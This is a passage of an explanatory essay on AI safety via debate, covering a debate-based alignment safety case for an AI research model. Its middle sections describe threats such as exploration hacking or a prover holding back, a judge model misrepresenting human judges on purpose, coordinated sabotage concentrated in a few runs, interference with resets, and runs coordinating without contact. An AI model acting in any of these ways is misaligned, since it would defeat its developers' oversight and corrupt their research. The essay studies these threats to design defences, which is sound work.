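Even if a rule had worked on the hardest questions and against the most devious human liars, the OpenAI team would have remained unsure whether it would work for superhuman debaters. The team thought gaining confidence about this "seems like a very hard problem". Irving and Askell also call the gap fundamental, because nobody can experiment on models that don't exist yet.

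It is unclear whether greater skill would favour a liar or its opponent. A more capable liar could build larger arguments and better predict what the judge will miss, but a more capable opponent could find more of the flaws. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but the debaters were models from 2024 or earlier, and the judges could rely on verified quotations.

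Debate may suit superhuman debaters better than human ones. The judge can draw conclusions about all the other lines of argument from a single one only if the debaters can foresee how the others would have gone, and people are not very good at this. A defender of debate suggested comparing it to a contest in which each side consults a large team of experts before every statement. Such debaters would catch small mistakes and rarely make them by accident, so the judge could treat even a small mistake as a deliberate lie and rule against whoever made it. Judging people this strictly would often punish honest mistakes.

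### What a safety case based on debate needs

In a safety case, developers set out their evidence that a system is safe for a particular use and explain why that evidence is enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for a model that does research inside an AI company. The model works in a datacentre with no outside connection for about 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then hands over something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. They would have to defend four claims:

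1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the model is in use, because developers keep judging its work by debate and retraining it.
4. In this setting, so few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

Trials with people can inform some of the conditions behind these claims much more than others:

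| Condition | What could undermine it | What trials with people can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds the best strategies | Exploration hacking, or training that gets stuck | Almost nothing |
| False arguments lose even if nobody can find the flaw | Obfuscated arguments | Examples, but not how often models would use them |
| Breaking arguments into parts favours the truth | Knowledge that comes from experience, or words that change meaning | Debates in which people look for such cases |
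| Human judgments have little systematic error | Biases and mistakes in reasoning | Direct measurements |
| A model can imitate the human judges | A judge model that misrepresents them on purpose | Human verdicts for comparison |
| Mistakes stay rare and harmless in use | New kinds of work, or coordinated mistakes | Little |

The most direct contribution is evidence about the quality of human judgment, which Buhl and colleagues propose to test with trial debates. In fields such as mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. But the judges may do worse in fields where nobody knows the answers, and they may have unnoticed biases. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case.

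Human trials also uncovered two of the threats to the second claim, which are obfuscated arguments and debaters changing what a word means. The sketch relies on prover–estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, but this requires assuming that arguments are stable. The protocol also has no cross-examination, so it doesn't stop a debater from changing a word's meaning. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will address both threats.

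Experiments with people can't test the first claim, that training will find an equilibrium, because people don't learn by having a program adjust their weights. The evidence from machine learning is thin too. The sketch's main support for the claim is that efficient methods exist for finding the equilibria of much simpler games. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model has not held back. One idea is to stop training the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

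To see what the fourth claim involves, suppose a research run consists of 200 actions, the model gets 1% of them wrong, and sabotaging the research takes at least ten bad actions. The average run then has two mistakes, and if mistakes are independent, only about one run in 25,000 has ten or more. But a model with harmful aims could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, and its error rate would still be 1%. The continual retraining and the resets are meant to make such coordination difficult. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a model might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs of one model might coordinate without contact.

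They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly, because developers mostly use them to justify a system they have already built. In the industries that invented safety cases, engineers use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, human trials would be most useful early on, when developers could still change the rules of the debate if they found a bias in the judges.

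### Where the two conditionals can fail

A payment rule that reliably gets helpful answers from human experts may not have a counterpart that can train models. The rule may have worked on people for some reason other than the incentive it created. And even if honesty is the best strategy under the rule, training still has to find that strategy, and the model has to keep to it afterwards.

In the photograph game, a rule that makes human experts honest might not do the same for a trained model. Suppose the judge always asks for 15 seconds of details and pays whichever debater names more of them. Human liars would usually lose, so experts who wanted the fee would tell the truth. But two copies of a model could describe an imaginary cat and a real dog equally fast, and the judge, who can check only a pixel or two, would often have no way to choose between them. The rule would then give the model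 no reason to be honest. Nobody has tested this with trained models, but it wouldn't require any unusual ability.

A defender of the claim could answer that the team never had in mind rules that depend on a human weakness. That is reasonable, but it means that a high win rate in a human trial is no longer enough, and researchers must also know why the honest side won.

The pessimistic claim is that if no rule makes human experts helpful, it will probably be hard to train superhuman models on open-ended tasks. Trials alone can't establish that no rule works, since there is always another one to try. The OpenAI team hoped a negative result would instead be a precise problem showing why debate is impossible for certain questions. Obfuscated arguments came closest to that. Irving and Askell thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment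 to become harder as models become more capable. Their reasoning makes sense for an obstacle that grows with the debaters' ability, as obfuscated arguments may, but not for one that exists only because the debaters are human.

Suppose, for instance, that human liars always escape by changing what their words mean. Because a person remembers the whole debate and can fit each new answer to it, every payment rule fails. A developer could still cross-examine copies of a model to expose the contradictions. If training with such copies proved stable, which the OpenAI team doubted, it could succeed even though every human trial had failed. This exception wouldn't refute the claim that a rule that fails with people will probably fail with models, but that claim would be a poor reason to abandon a rule that couldn't be properly tested with people.
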